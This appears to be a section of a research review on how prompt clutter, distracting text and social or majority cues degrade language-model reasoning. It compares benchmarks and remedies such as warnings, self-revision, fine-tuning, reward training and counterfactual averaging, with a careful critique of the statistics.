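Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark, CogLoadBench, that keeps the problem fixed and changes only its presentation. It has three families of problem:

- **Word problems.** Julia owns 276 tarts, hands out 4 sets of 11, gets 19 back and loses 10. How many does she have?
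- **Chains.** Five steps turn one invented substance into another, and the model has to say which substance the last one came from.
- **Analogies.** Pairs of related words carry codes, such as "ho" for Nevada and "!ho" for Las Vegas. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new pair.

The prompt usually contains several problems of the same family and ends by repeating the one the model must answer. The researchers tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 200 problems per family for each kind of load. The table gives average accuracy in per cent before and after each change, with the difference in brackets. The starting figures differ because the tests used different sets of problems.

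| Change to the prompt | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 problem to 50 (20 for analogies) | 89.3 → 75.3 (−14.0) | 93.3 → 78.6 (−14.7) | 75.5 → 38.3 (−37.2) |
| Other problems resemble the target | 87.8 → 79.7 (−8.1) | 93.8 → 97.8 (+4.0) | 52.3 → 21.0 (−31.3) |
| Second task: remember three words | 88.3 → 88.5 (+0.2) | 97.2 → 95.9 (−1.3) | 45.0 → 38.5 (−6.5) |
| Second task: count the word "the" | 88.3 → 82.2 (−6.1) | 97.2 → 94.8 (−2.4) | 45.0 → 40.8 (−4.2) |
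| Second task: multiply 34 by 26 | 88.3 → 85.1 (−3.2) | 97.2 → 94.3 (−2.9) | 45.0 → 38.6 (−6.4) |
| Steps shuffled within each problem | 89.5 → 76.3 (−13.2) | 97.9 → 95.4 (−2.5) | 49.7 → 29.0 (−20.7) |
| Steps shuffled across problems | 89.5 → 55.1 (−34.4) | 97.9 → 83.7 (−14.2) | 49.7 → 18.5 (−31.2) |
| Part of the problem left to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 (−7.9) | 91.3 → 54.4 (−36.9) | 48.6 → 37.3 (−11.3) |

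Length explains only part of this. Accuracy on word problems and chains was 2.5 points lower with 20 problems in the prompt than with one. Shuffling the steps across problems, which adds no text, lowered accuracy by 14 to 34 points.

The memory task ("silently remember the sequence: TIGER, RED, JULY") is the closest to the human experiments, and it had little effect on two of the three families. The average change on word problems was +0.2 points, but four models lost between 1 and 6 points while Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.5. The accuracy scores also count only the main answer, so they don't show whether a model did the second task. A model that skips it has not really been under load, and neither has a person who forgets the grid in the human experiments.

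Some of the drops may come from changes to the problems themselves. In the word problems, the researchers replaced a name with "the first person mentioned" so that the model would have something to infer. With ten problems in the prompt, a model could reasonably take this phrase to mean the first person in the whole prompt. In the analogies, they hid all but one of the example outputs, which left less evidence for the rule.

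Gupta, Liu and Zou also trained a small program to recognise high-load prompts from a model's activations before the model answers. They scored the program by the chance that it ranks a random high-load prompt above a random low-load one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored at least 0.92 for every kind of load except missing information (0.71). When they made the problems themselves harder, for example by writing "7 boxes of 9 stickers" instead of 63, answer accuracy on word problems fell by 17 points but the program's score barely changed. So difficulty and presentation seem to affect the models differently.

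The kinds of load also differ. The program recognised second tasks, similar distractors and missing information at near chance (0.46 to 0.58) when its training had not included that kind of load. This fits poorly with the idea that every kind of load uses up the same limited capacity. A remedy that works with a long prompt may therefore still fail when the facts are out of order.

Larger models are also affected. Gupta, Liu and Zou asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models 200 questions about legal contracts and 200 about scientific papers. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct answer.

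| Change to the prompt | Contracts | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated passages or papers instead of none | −26.9 | −22.0 |
| Similar ones instead of unrelated ones | −10.3 | −2.7 |
| Extra questions to answer | −12.1 | −8.2 |

GPT-5's score on contracts fell from 68.5 to 40.8 when 49 other passages surrounded the right one. The researchers then tried to reverse the loss in the two Qwen3 models by shifting the models' activations away from the pattern typical of high load, but this recovered only 0.42 points on average.

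None of these tests shows that load makes heuristic errors more common. Most of the problems have no tempting wrong answer, so a model under load may just make more random mistakes. Similar distractors in the analogies come closest to creating a tempting wrong answer, because they suggest a competing rule.

### Irrelevant text between the facts

Adapala (2025) tested the effect of irrelevant text on models, with a control for length, in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*. The benchmark has 200 questions that require combining several facts: 50 from company filings, 100 about sets of related Wikipedia articles and 50 about new or obscure knowledge. Irrelevant passages made up 20, 50 or 80% of the load and were placed either between the relevant passages or before all of them. The length control used neutral filler as the extra text. Five models answered each question ten times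 per condition.

| Model | Relevant text only | Neutral filler | Irrelevant text between facts (80%) | Irrelevant text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 82% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 60% | 55% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the Gemini results are informative. A 70-billion-parameter model scored exactly zero on clean questions, so its score couldn't fall any further, and a zero from a model that size suggests a problem with the format or scoring as much as a lack of ability. GPT-4o's results are also hard to interpret because about a third of its replies initially lacked a final answer, and 12% remained unusable after corrections.

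Gemini's accuracy fell from 85% to 82%, 78% and then 72% as the amount of irrelevant text increased. Neutral filler lowered accuracy by only 3 points, which could be due to chance, so length alone probably doesn't explain the decline. But the 95% intervals for filler (76 to 88%) and for the heaviest load (64 to 80%) overlap. The ten repetitions add little certainty because Adapala switched off the models' usual randomness.

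Adapala theorizes that a model is overloaded once relevant and irrelevant text together exceed its capacity, and that performance then drops sharply. The steady decline doesn't match this pattern, although averaging over questions with different thresholds could hide the sharp drops. Adapala also warns that a safeguard that adds text to the prompt could make overload worse, but did not test one.

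### Does longer reasoning help?

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more reasoning increases heuristic errors, though it should reduce them if they are just hasty answers. They varied the length of reasoning by setting a budget for it. They also let nine models reason freely, took five answers to each question, and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

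One task says "You have an apple and an orange", adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have. With little or no reasoning, nearly every answer was right. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 85 to 90% as its reasoning grew, both when the researchers set a reasoning budget and when the model determined the length itself. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 got about 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest, but its accuracy did not show a similar fall when the researchers set the budget. R1 may therefore have written more because it was already confused, as confused models tend to do. The budget results for Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that the extra reasoning itself lowered accuracy.

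Another version imitates famous puzzles. One question describes a room of n people, gives a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and began a complicated solution. This is a heuristic error, since familiar wording usually does call for the familiar method. In this version, adding irrelevant statements tended to make models more accurate, most clearly OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues think the added statements made the puzzle harder to recognise. Load can therefore make a shortcut less likely as well as weaken reasoning, so a study of remedies can't assume that errors will rise with load.

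The effect of reasoning length on accuracy depends on the model and the task. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences. It also raised o3's accuracy when the distractors were pieces of code and the researchers set the reasoning budget. The models tested were from 2025, so the newest ones may behave differently. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Noise* that the more a distracting text resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less often they were right. Longer distracting texts did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models seem to have used the extra reasoning on material that looked relevant.

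### The experiment that the question needs

To find out whether a remedy still works under added load, researchers have to measure errors with and without it, at both low and high load.

| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without the remedy | 20% | 50% |
| Errors with the remedy | 10% | 45% |
| Benefit in percentage points | 10 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 10% |

The remedy cuts errors from 20% to 10% at low load but only from 50% to 45% at high load, so its benefit shrinks by 5 percentage points. Testing the remedy only at high load would show the small benefit but not that it was larger at low load. Testing the effect of load only with the remedy in place would show errors rising by 35 points, from 10% to 45%, but not that they would have risen by 30 points without the remedy.

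The two ways of expressing the benefit can change in opposite directions as load increases. If errors with the remedy at high load were 35% instead of 45%, the benefit would grow from 10 points at low load to 15 at high load, but the share of errors removed would shrink from 50% to 30%. Researchers should decide which measure they care about before seeing the results.

A change of 5 points is also hard to detect. If each of the four conditions had its own set of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the measured change would be about 12 points either way. Detecting a 5-point change in four studies out of five would take around 2,300 questions per condition, or somewhat fewer if all four conditions used the same questions.

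Ceiling effects can create a false result. A model that makes only 2% errors at low load can improve by at most 2 points there. If load raises its errors to 30% and the remedy cuts them to 20%, the remedy seems to work better under load, but only because there were more errors to remove. Claude Opus 4.6 would be a poor choice for this experiment because it got every trap right in Li and colleagues' paired test. At the other extreme, a model that is guessing between two options is wrong half the time, and a warning may still influence its reasoning without changing its answers. The questions should be of medium difficulty in all four conditions.

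Prompts should be matched for length because a warning adds text. If the warning has 40 words, the prompt without it should have 40 neutral words in the same place. The high-load prompt should also have a low-load partner of equal length, as with Adapala's neutral filler or the shuffled steps in CogLoadBench. Otherwise the experiment can't separate the effect of a harder presentation from the effect of a longer prompt. A fine-tuned model is tested without a warning, so a fair comparison would give it the neutral words too.

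Each condition should also include trap-free versions of the questions. Load might make a model more cautious in general, and if every question were a trap, that caution would look like fewer errors.

### Partial tests

None of the studies covered so far added load when testing a warning or a model trained to resist a heuristic, though some include parts of this experiment.

Sovrano and colleagues' software dilemmas come closest to testing whether a remedy holds on harder problems. Telling models to state best practices before deciding roughly halved the share of answers that changed with a cue overall, but reduced it by only 28% on the dilemmas that took the most steps to solve. This matches the pattern in the invented example, but the reduction on the hard dilemmas could be due to chance, and the dilemmas differed in more than the number of steps.

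Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits, with and without worked examples, at different reasoning lengths. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. Without examples, several models did worse as their reasoning budget grew, and Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. With 8 or 16 examples of other students and their grades, performance stayed flat in eight of the nine models. So for the models that had got worse, the examples helped more when the reasoning was longer. However, the examples gave the models real data about which habits matter, which a warning does not.

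Lee and colleagues compared prompting with training when prompts contain distracting text. They added random documents, an unrelated chat, or a misleading passage written by a language model to resemble the question to questions from eleven existing tests. One of the tests, BBQ, checks whether models answer from social stereotypes. Misleading passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's BBQ score from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models still scored 90% and 87%, although Lee and colleagues cite the scores with misleading passages as evidence that random text is enough to cause such failures.

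They then tried four remedies on three open models. The first was a prompt designed to help models find and use information in long texts. The other three were supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of reinforcement learning, all using new training data that included distracting text. One kind of reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, and the other also rewarded quoting or paraphrasing the helpful part of the prompt. The table gives BBQ accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of clutter.

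| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 56.1% | 83.2% |
| Prompt | 83.0% | 64.9% | 88.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.3% | 63.6% | 74.2% |
| Reward for the answer | 81.6% | 52.0% | 86.0% |
| Reward for the answer and the source | 83.7% | 64.1% | 88.5% |

Lee and colleagues do not report the remedies' scores on clean prompts, so their figures show which remedies still helped in cluttered prompts but not how much the clutter reduced each benefit.

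### Does training survive load better than an instruction?

Fine-tuning could plausibly hold up better than an instruction as the prompt gets longer. An instruction competes with all the other text in the prompt, so it may have less influence as more text is added. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the follow-up study of the car-wash question, makes this claim in its title. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt contains.

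But the model's behaviour still depends on the prompt. A model that has learned to resist a shortcut must first recognise the situation, and clutter can make that harder too. Such learning can also be narrow. Two versions of consistency training lost nearly all their effect when the cue moved from the start of the prompt to the end.

The BBQ results also don't show that training generally works better than prompting. The prompt did about as well as the best form of reinforcement learning in all three models, and much better than supervised fine-tuning in two of them. Every model's score without clutter is a whole-number percentage, which suggests that Lee and colleagues used only about 100 BBQ questions, so small differences mean little.

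Across all eleven tests, training that rewarded both the answer and the source gave the highest average for every model and every kind of clutter. The prompt lowered the average in four of the nine combinations of model and clutter. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it in eight, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model losing abilities it had before. The sizes of the gains are less reliable than the ranking. The averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score, and more than half of the largest gain (306%) comes from one test of tool use where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 7.2%. The eleven scores behind another published average, 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, give 44.7 instead, which reduces that gain from 55% to 25%.

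So the kind of training matters at least as much as the choice between training and prompting. The most successful kind rewarded models for finding the useful text among the clutter, and its training data contained the same kinds of clutter as the test. The results therefore don't show whether resistance learned on short, uncluttered questions would persist in a cluttered prompt.

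## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same tests

Most studies of prompting use different models, cues and questions from studies of training, so comparing their scores doesn't show which approach works better. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by testing a prompt and three kinds of training on the same models. Three other studies also test both approaches. Reward training worked better than a warning in the study of majority opinion, but prompts worked better than training in the two studies of social stereotypes.

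### A cue that is right half the time

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* that a model will stop relying on a cue if the cue doesn't help predict which answer earns a reward. Their method, Epistemic Independence Training, shows the model a question with two options, followed by a sentence such as "90% of people believe option B is better". The claimed majority is right for half of the training questions.

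The model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. An answer in the required format earns 0.1 points, and the rest of the score depends on the answer and the cue:

| | Majority is right | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers correctly | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Model answers wrongly | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The model gets a bonus of 0.5 for resisting a wrong majority but none for agreeing with a right one, because rewarding agreement could teach it to agree every time.

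Under the full scoring, a model that always follows the majority averages (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 points, less than the 0.425 expected from random guessing, which is the average of the four cells. A model that answers every question correctly averages 1.25. If only correctness counted, following the majority and guessing would score the same, because both are right half the time.

However, a model that always contradicts the majority scores (−0.3 + 1.5) / 2 = 0.60, which is also more than guessing. Suppose the model gives the majority's option a probability q of being right. Choosing that option scores q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and choosing the other scores 1.5(1 − q) − 0.3q. The majority's option scores higher only when q is above about 0.61. So the model is rewarded for some distrust of the majority when it is unsure, although the stated aim is to make it ignore the cue.

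Balancing the cues does not seem to have been enough without this extra pressure. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the trained model was no better than the original, even though the cue was just as uninformative.

Balancing the training data mattered. Wang and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without the majority cue. Training the 4-billion-parameter model only on wrong majorities raised this rate from 63.6% to 84.2% when the majority was wrong, but lowered it from 90.4% to 71.2% when the majority was right, because the model had learned to reject majorities. Training on the balanced mixture gave 80.0% and 89.7%, respectively.

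### Why half works only with two options

With four options, random guessing is right 25% of the time. If the cue were still right half the time, following it would double that accuracy, and training would reward the model for following the cue whenever it was uncertain.

A cue is uninformative only if it is right as often as a random guess and the wrong cues are spread evenly over the other options. A random guess is right one time in four with four options and one time in ten with ten. A cue that is right less often is evidence against the option it points to.

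Wang and colleagues trained only on questions with two options but also tested the 4-billion-parameter model on questions with ten. The share of answers that stayed the same rose from 84.4% to 87.2% with a wrong majority and from 37.5% to 50.8% with a wrong claim of authority. The resistance partly carried over to the new format, though wrong claims of authority still changed about half of the answers.

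### A warning, imitation and rewards on two models

The main comparison used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The training set had 4,637 questions on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the test set had 432 on biology, computer science, economics and health. The warning told the model to judge information independently of any reported consensus. The supervised version learned to imitate correct, reasoned answers to the same questions the reward version trained on. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

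| | 1.7B, no cue | 1.7B, right majority | 1.7B, wrong majority | 4B, no cue | 4B, right majority | 4B, wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.3% | 81.4% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| Warning | 82.4% | 83.6% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 64.9% |
| Supervised | 52.1% | 55.5% | 59.8% | 82.0% | 85.2% | 80.5% |
| Reward | 85.1% | 85.2% | 78.4% | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

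The warning raised the smaller model's score against wrong majorities but lowered the larger model's by 5.2 points. That loss could be due to chance, because the margin of error for a change in score on 432 questions is about 6 points. Reward training raised scores by 10.1 and 13.2 points, well outside that margin.

The test includes cases where the majority is right, so it also shows whether the models became more selective. If the action is choosing the majority's option, selectivity is accuracy when the majority is right plus accuracy when it is wrong, minus 1. Reward training raised selectivity from 0.50 to 0.64 in the smaller model and from 0.54 to 0.75 in the larger one. The warning raised it to 0.59 in the smaller model but lowered it to 0.38 in the larger one.

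Reward training reduced the effect of wrong cues on the 4B model but not that of correct ones, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that consistency training weakened both about equally. Before reward training, a wrong majority lowered the 4B model's score by 6.9 points compared with no cue, and a right majority raised it by 6.8. Afterwards, a wrong majority lowered it by 1.1 points and a right one raised it by 7.5.

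Imitation did almost as well as rewards on the 4B model, and the 2.8-point gap when the majority was wrong could easily be chance. The evidence for preferring rewards comes mainly from the 1.7B model, where imitation reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing even without a cue.

Some of the gain on the 4B model may be unrelated to cues. Its original accuracy without a cue was 7.3 points below the 1.7B model's, which is odd for a larger model in the same family. On a separate validation set, the warning lowered its accuracy without a cue from 66.2% to 40.9%, well below chance. Scores that low suggest some answers were unusable, perhaps because they were cut off or in the wrong format. Reward training reinforces readable answers, so it may have fixed this problem too.

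The larger models did not match the trained 4B model. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% against wrong majorities and Qwen3-14B scored 75.2%. Reward training raised the 8B model's score to 77.4%, still below that of the trained 4B model.

Two older training methods, designed to find rules that work equally well with and without the cue, came close to reward training on the 4B model, scoring 78.6% and 80.3% against wrong majorities. The published figures for reward training may also be slightly higher than a typical training run would give. The published share of answers that stayed the same is 80.0%, but the three repeated training runs that Wang and colleagues list gave 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.7%.

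### Transfer to other cues

Training used only majority claims, so the tests with other cues show how far the resistance carries over. One of these cues was a claim of authority, such as "Field experts recommend option B". When the claim was wrong, training raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 70.4% to 80.5%. It raised the 4B model's accuracy only from 73.1% to 75.6%, although that model's accuracy without a cue rose by 7.4 points. A wrong claim of authority therefore lowered the 4B model's accuracy by 8.8 points relative to no cue after training, compared with 3.9 points before.

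Wang and colleagues also gave the 4B model correct claims of authority to test whether training had made it too likely to reject them. The benefit of these claims grew from 7.3 to 12.7 points after training. They conclude that the model learned to check such claims rather than reject them. But wrong claims also lowered its performance more in the main test, so it may just have become more likely to follow claims of authority.

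The largest reported transfer is to irrelevant personal facts, such as a remark that someone practises karate. When the fact came with the wrong option, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. The starting figure is doubtful, and a large part of the 39-point gain may come from an error in it. The original model has almost exactly the same four distraction scores on the validation and test sets, which contain different questions. The original model also kept at least 90% of its answers when Wang and colleagues added such facts to two other tests, MedQA (medical exams) and HellaSwag (everyday situations).

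The model's resistance did not extend to option order. After training, the 4B model was right 90.4% of the time when the correct option came first and 40.9% when it came second. The share of answers that stayed the same with the correct option in second place fell from 38.6% to 36.4%. These percentages fit a sample of about 44 questions, so the change may be a single answer. Consistency training had also barely reduced the effect of option order.

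On other tests and models, training helped but left high error rates. When the cue was a wrong claim of authority, the 4B model's accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 26.5% to 43.0%, compared with 85.0% without a cue. The same training raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy against wrong majorities from 25.4% to 38.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

### Independent language without reasoning

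Wang and colleagues also read samples of the models' written reasoning. They asked for the least perfect square with three different prime factors, offered 900 and 100 as choices, and added that 61 people believed the answer was 900. The supervised model wrote that it should not let popular opinion influence its judgement, and chose 100 without factorising either number. The popular answer was correct, since 900 is 2² × 3² × 5² and 100 is only 2² × 5².

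They counted such patterns in about 50 responses per method:

| | Original | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language about thinking independently | 15% | 89% | 72% |
| Uses knowledge of the subject | 34% | 12% | 87% |
| Calculates or derives something | 45% | 12% | 91% |
| Disagrees with the cue and gives a reason | 8% | 5% | 78% |

Supervised training rewards a model for reproducing the wording of its examples, and a sentence about independence is easier to reproduce than a calculation. Wang and colleagues offer this only as a plausible explanation, because their two kinds of training differ in several ways.

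The pattern fits the 1.7B supervised model, which answered at chance, better than the 4B version, which got 82.0% right without a cue. The 4B model must often have used relevant knowledge, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning. The percentages are also approximate, since a figure such as 89% cannot come from exactly 50 responses.

### Guided self-revision for stereotypes

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues reached a different ranking in *Debias It Yourself* (September 2026). They borrowed five practices that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people: replacing a stereotype with a fairer explanation, imagining someone who contradicts it, considering the person as an individual, taking that person's perspective, and recalling a positive encounter.

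Each practice has three steps. In the practice of looking at the individual, for example, a model given the claim that women are too emotional to be good leaders is meant to notice that the claim judges a whole group, gather facts about a particular leader such as Angela Merkel, and adjust the judgement.

The models received these steps in the prompt, through supervised fine-tuning, or as instructions for revising their first answer. Raj and colleagues also combined fine-tuning with each of the other two methods. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B on five sets of questions about stereotypes, and ranked these methods alongside eleven existing remedies.

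Guided self-revision alone and guided self-revision combined with fine-tuning ranked in the top two on every model. The combination ranked first on the 8B model, and self-revision alone ranked first on the two larger ones. Fine-tuning alone gave smaller and less consistent improvements. The rankings are averages over the five tests, so they don't show how far apart the methods were.

The study also compares learning from the prompt with fine-tuning fairly directly, because the examples for both came from the same collection. Giving the model only the steps, with no worked example, did about as well as the leading methods. Adding an example did not reliably help, and on two models it lowered accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect. The same material was thus more useful as an instruction than as training data, at least in the amount Raj and colleagues used. Each training run used 500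 examples about stereotypes and 100 general ones, and went through them only two or three times.

To test transfer, they trained the 8B model on gender stereotypes alone and measured bias on other subjects, such as religion and age. Bias fell by up to 14.8%, though the paper elsewhere gives this figure in percentage points. In the versions with self-revision, the instruction to look for stereotypes could also have contributed to the drop, because it applies to any group.

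The models remained about as accurate on three reasoning tests, so they had not just become vague. But low bias scores don't prove better judgement. Two of the five bias tests compare a stereotyped sentence with its opposite, and a model that preferred each sentence half the time would get a perfect score. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models handle social information differently or have become better at producing answers that score well.

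### Eight methods on one benchmark

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares four prompting methods on seven models and four training methods on up to six of them. The first test uses questions from BBQ, the stereotype test that Lee and colleagues also used, but only those where the text doesn't contain the answer. For example, a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model has to say which of them is productive. An answer counts as free of bias if the model says it can't tell or picks the option that goes against the stereotype. The second test uses five-turn conversations, in which the model's last reply must be free of bias.

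Supervised fine-tuning used only sentences that go against a stereotype, while direct preference optimization paired each of them with a stereotyped sentence to avoid. Safe RLHF is reinforcement learning with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Weight subtraction trains a deliberately biased copy of the model, then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction. The table averages the results for the four models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that were tested with all eight methods.

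| Method | Questions: free of bias | Questions: "can't tell" | Conversations: free of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 31% | 69% |
| Warning | 66% | 43% | 91% |
| Self-revision | 75% | 56% | 87% |
| Rewritten prompt | 88% | 81% | 76% |
| Step-by-step reasoning that avoids bias | 81% | 67% | 95% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56% | 6% | 74% |
| Direct preference optimization | 62% | 39% | 74% |
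| Weight subtraction | 83% | 72% | 74% |
| Safe RLHF | 44% | 5% | 60% |

Prompting did better overall, and weight subtraction was the only training method that came close to it on the questions. But weight subtraction also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect from 94% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization changed general accuracy by at most 2 points.

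The supervised average is uncertain because Xu and colleagues list Mistral's score as 81.2% in one place and 41.2% in another. Supervised training doesn't look good with either score, and the lower one would reduce the average to 46%.

A larger problem is that "can't tell" is a correct answer to every question, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100%. Two of the three best scores came from methods that gave it at least 72% of the time. BBQ also has versions where the text does contain the answer, for instance by saying which colleague finished more work. Xu and colleagues left these out, so their test can't show whether a model recognises missing evidence or would reply "can't tell" regardless.

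The prompts also had an advantage on the questions because they named the kind of bias at issue, such as age or disability, while the trained models received no such hint.

On the questions, self-revision used 1.3 times as many tokens as the warning, step-by-step reasoning used 1.8 times as many, and rewriting used 5.7 times as many. Rewriting was also less reliable in the long conversations, where it sometimes changed the meaning of the user's request.

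### Why the studies disagree

The kind of error explains part of the disagreement. On the stereotype questions, the right response is often to decline to guess, and a prompt can give almost that exact instruction. Wang and colleagues' questions require some knowledge of biology or economics. A warning about majorities doesn't supply that knowledge, and it can steer the model away from a majority that is right.

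The number of passes matters too. Wang and colleagues tried only a warning that the model reads before its single answer, whereas Raj and colleagues' best methods give the model a second pass with specific steps. But a second pass isn't always better, since step-by-step reasoning in a single pass did better than self-revision on both tests in Xu and colleagues' results.

The amount of training also varied greatly. Based on its published settings, reward training used roughly 110,000 scored answers from the 4B model, while each fine-tuning run by Raj and colleagues used 600 examples. Raj and colleagues might have found a different ranking with more stereotype examples.

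The models in BiasFreeBench went through about 8,500 training examples up to twenty times, so a lack of training doesn't explain their weak results after training. The content of the examples is a better explanation. One example follows "The physicist was getting ready to go to work" with a sentence describing a young woman with perfect vision. This teaches the model to assert a detail that goes against the stereotype, but the correct answer to the test questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. After supervised training, the models gave that answer only 6% of the time, down from 31%.

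Wang and colleagues, by contrast, trained and tested on the same type of cue in the same two-option format. Fine-tuning had the largest advantage where training most closely resembled the test, and it brought no gain on option order, where training did not closely resemble the test. None of the three studies compared reward training with guided self-revision, the strongest versions of fine-tuning and prompting respectively.

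### Averaging over edited copies

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues make several copies of a question that differ only in the cue, run the model on each copy, and average the answers. This remedy requires neither retraining nor a warning.

Suppose a user asks a model to grade a solution to a mathematics problem and adds "I think this solution is correct". The method also creates a copy of the prompt that says "incorrect" instead and one that says "I'm unsure". If the model's probabilities that the solution is correct are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 on the three versions, the average is 0.6. The average would be the same whichever of these opinions the user had written, because the method would produce the same three versions.

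In general, the prediction for a text x is

f(x) = Σ w(s) · p(x with cue s)

where p is the model's probability, the sum runs over all versions s of the cue, and the weights w(s) add up to 1.

Equal weights have a useful property under the assumptions that Matton and colleagues make. They assume that the cue moves the model's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by a fixed amount that is the same for every solution:

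λ(s) = log(P(s given correct) / P(s given incorrect))

If an opinion accompanied 95% of correct solutions in training and 5% of incorrect ones, λ is log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. Each copy shifts every solution by the same amount, so a solution that looks better on its merits gets a higher probability in every copy and a higher average. The average therefore ranks solutions as well as possible without the cue, though the probabilities may be too high or too low.

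The ideal weight for each version of the cue is the probability with which it occurred alongside such content in training. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to the text of each copy. They also provide checks for deciding whether to trust these estimates or use equal weights, and the checks don't require knowing the correct answers.

They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on 2,600 mathematics solutions and 582 biographies. For the biographies, the model had to tell attorneys from paralegals, and the cue was the person's gender. For some tests, they first fine-tuned the models on data in which the cue went with the answer 95% of the time. The test data reversed this link. The table gives the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The last column compares these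 results with those of models fine-tuned on data where the cue was uninformative.

| Task and earlier fine-tuning | Ordinary use | Equal-weight average | Balanced fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, on the label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics, on the whole text | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Biographies, on the label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Biographies, on the whole text | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
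| Mathematics, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | Not applicable |
| Biographies, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | Not applicable |

Averaging nearly matched balanced fine-tuning in three of the four comparisons. Estimated weights did better than equal weights after fine-tuning on the whole text (0.745 for mathematics), but worse after fine-tuning on only the label.

In the row for mathematics without fine-tuning, averaging removed the influence of the user's opinion, but the models then ranked solutions only slightly better than chance, because they lack the ability to grade mathematics and averaging can't supply it.

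The method also requires someone to know the cue and all its versions beforehand, and it discards correct opinions along with wrong ones. Averaging over distances could help with the car-wash question but would ruin the answer to the coffee-shop question, where distance should matter. Whoever sets up the copies has to know whether the cue matters, which the model fails to notice.

### The remedies side by side

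The table combines these results with those on single methods. For changes in points from warnings, supervised training and reward training, the first figure is for Qwen3-1.7B and the second is for Qwen3-4B. The figures for new cues are accuracy with wrong claims of authority. "No test" means none of the studies discussed provides a result. The load column has the most gaps. Its entries come from partial tests, none of which compared a remedy's benefit on the same questions at low and high load.

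| Remedy | New types of cue | When the cue or the intuitive answer is right | Accuracy without a cue | Load | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | General warnings help a little; specific ones must name the cue | +2.2 and −10.4 points | −1.9 and −1.6 points | No test | A few words per request |
| Procedure | Stating good practice first helped with most biases, but not hindsight | Selectivity clearly rose in 1 of 12 paired comparisons | Unchanged in one small model, 11 points lower in another | Smaller benefit on harder dilemmas, perhaps by chance | Longer answers |
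| Rewritten question | Can find cues that nobody listed, but misses some | No test; deletes correct cues too | No test | Gained 30 points on short questions, 7 in conversations | At least one extra pass |
| Self-revision | Guided revision worked across several stereotypes | No test | Steady with guidance; often lower without it | No test | At least one extra pass |
| Consistency training | Partial, and some cues gained influence | Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones | Up to 5 points lower, and 9 on one general test | No test | None after training |
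| Supervised fine-tuning | −25.9 and +1.1 points | −25.9 and +1.4 points | −32.2 and +5.0 points | Lowered the average in 8 of 9 tests with clutter | None after training |
| Reward training | +10.1 and +2.5 points; no gain on option order | +3.8 and +8.1 points | +0.8 and +7.4 points | Best average in clutter, after training with clutter | None after training |
| Averaging over copies | Only cues that someone has listed | Correct cues lose all influence | No test | No test | One run per version of the cue, plus editing |
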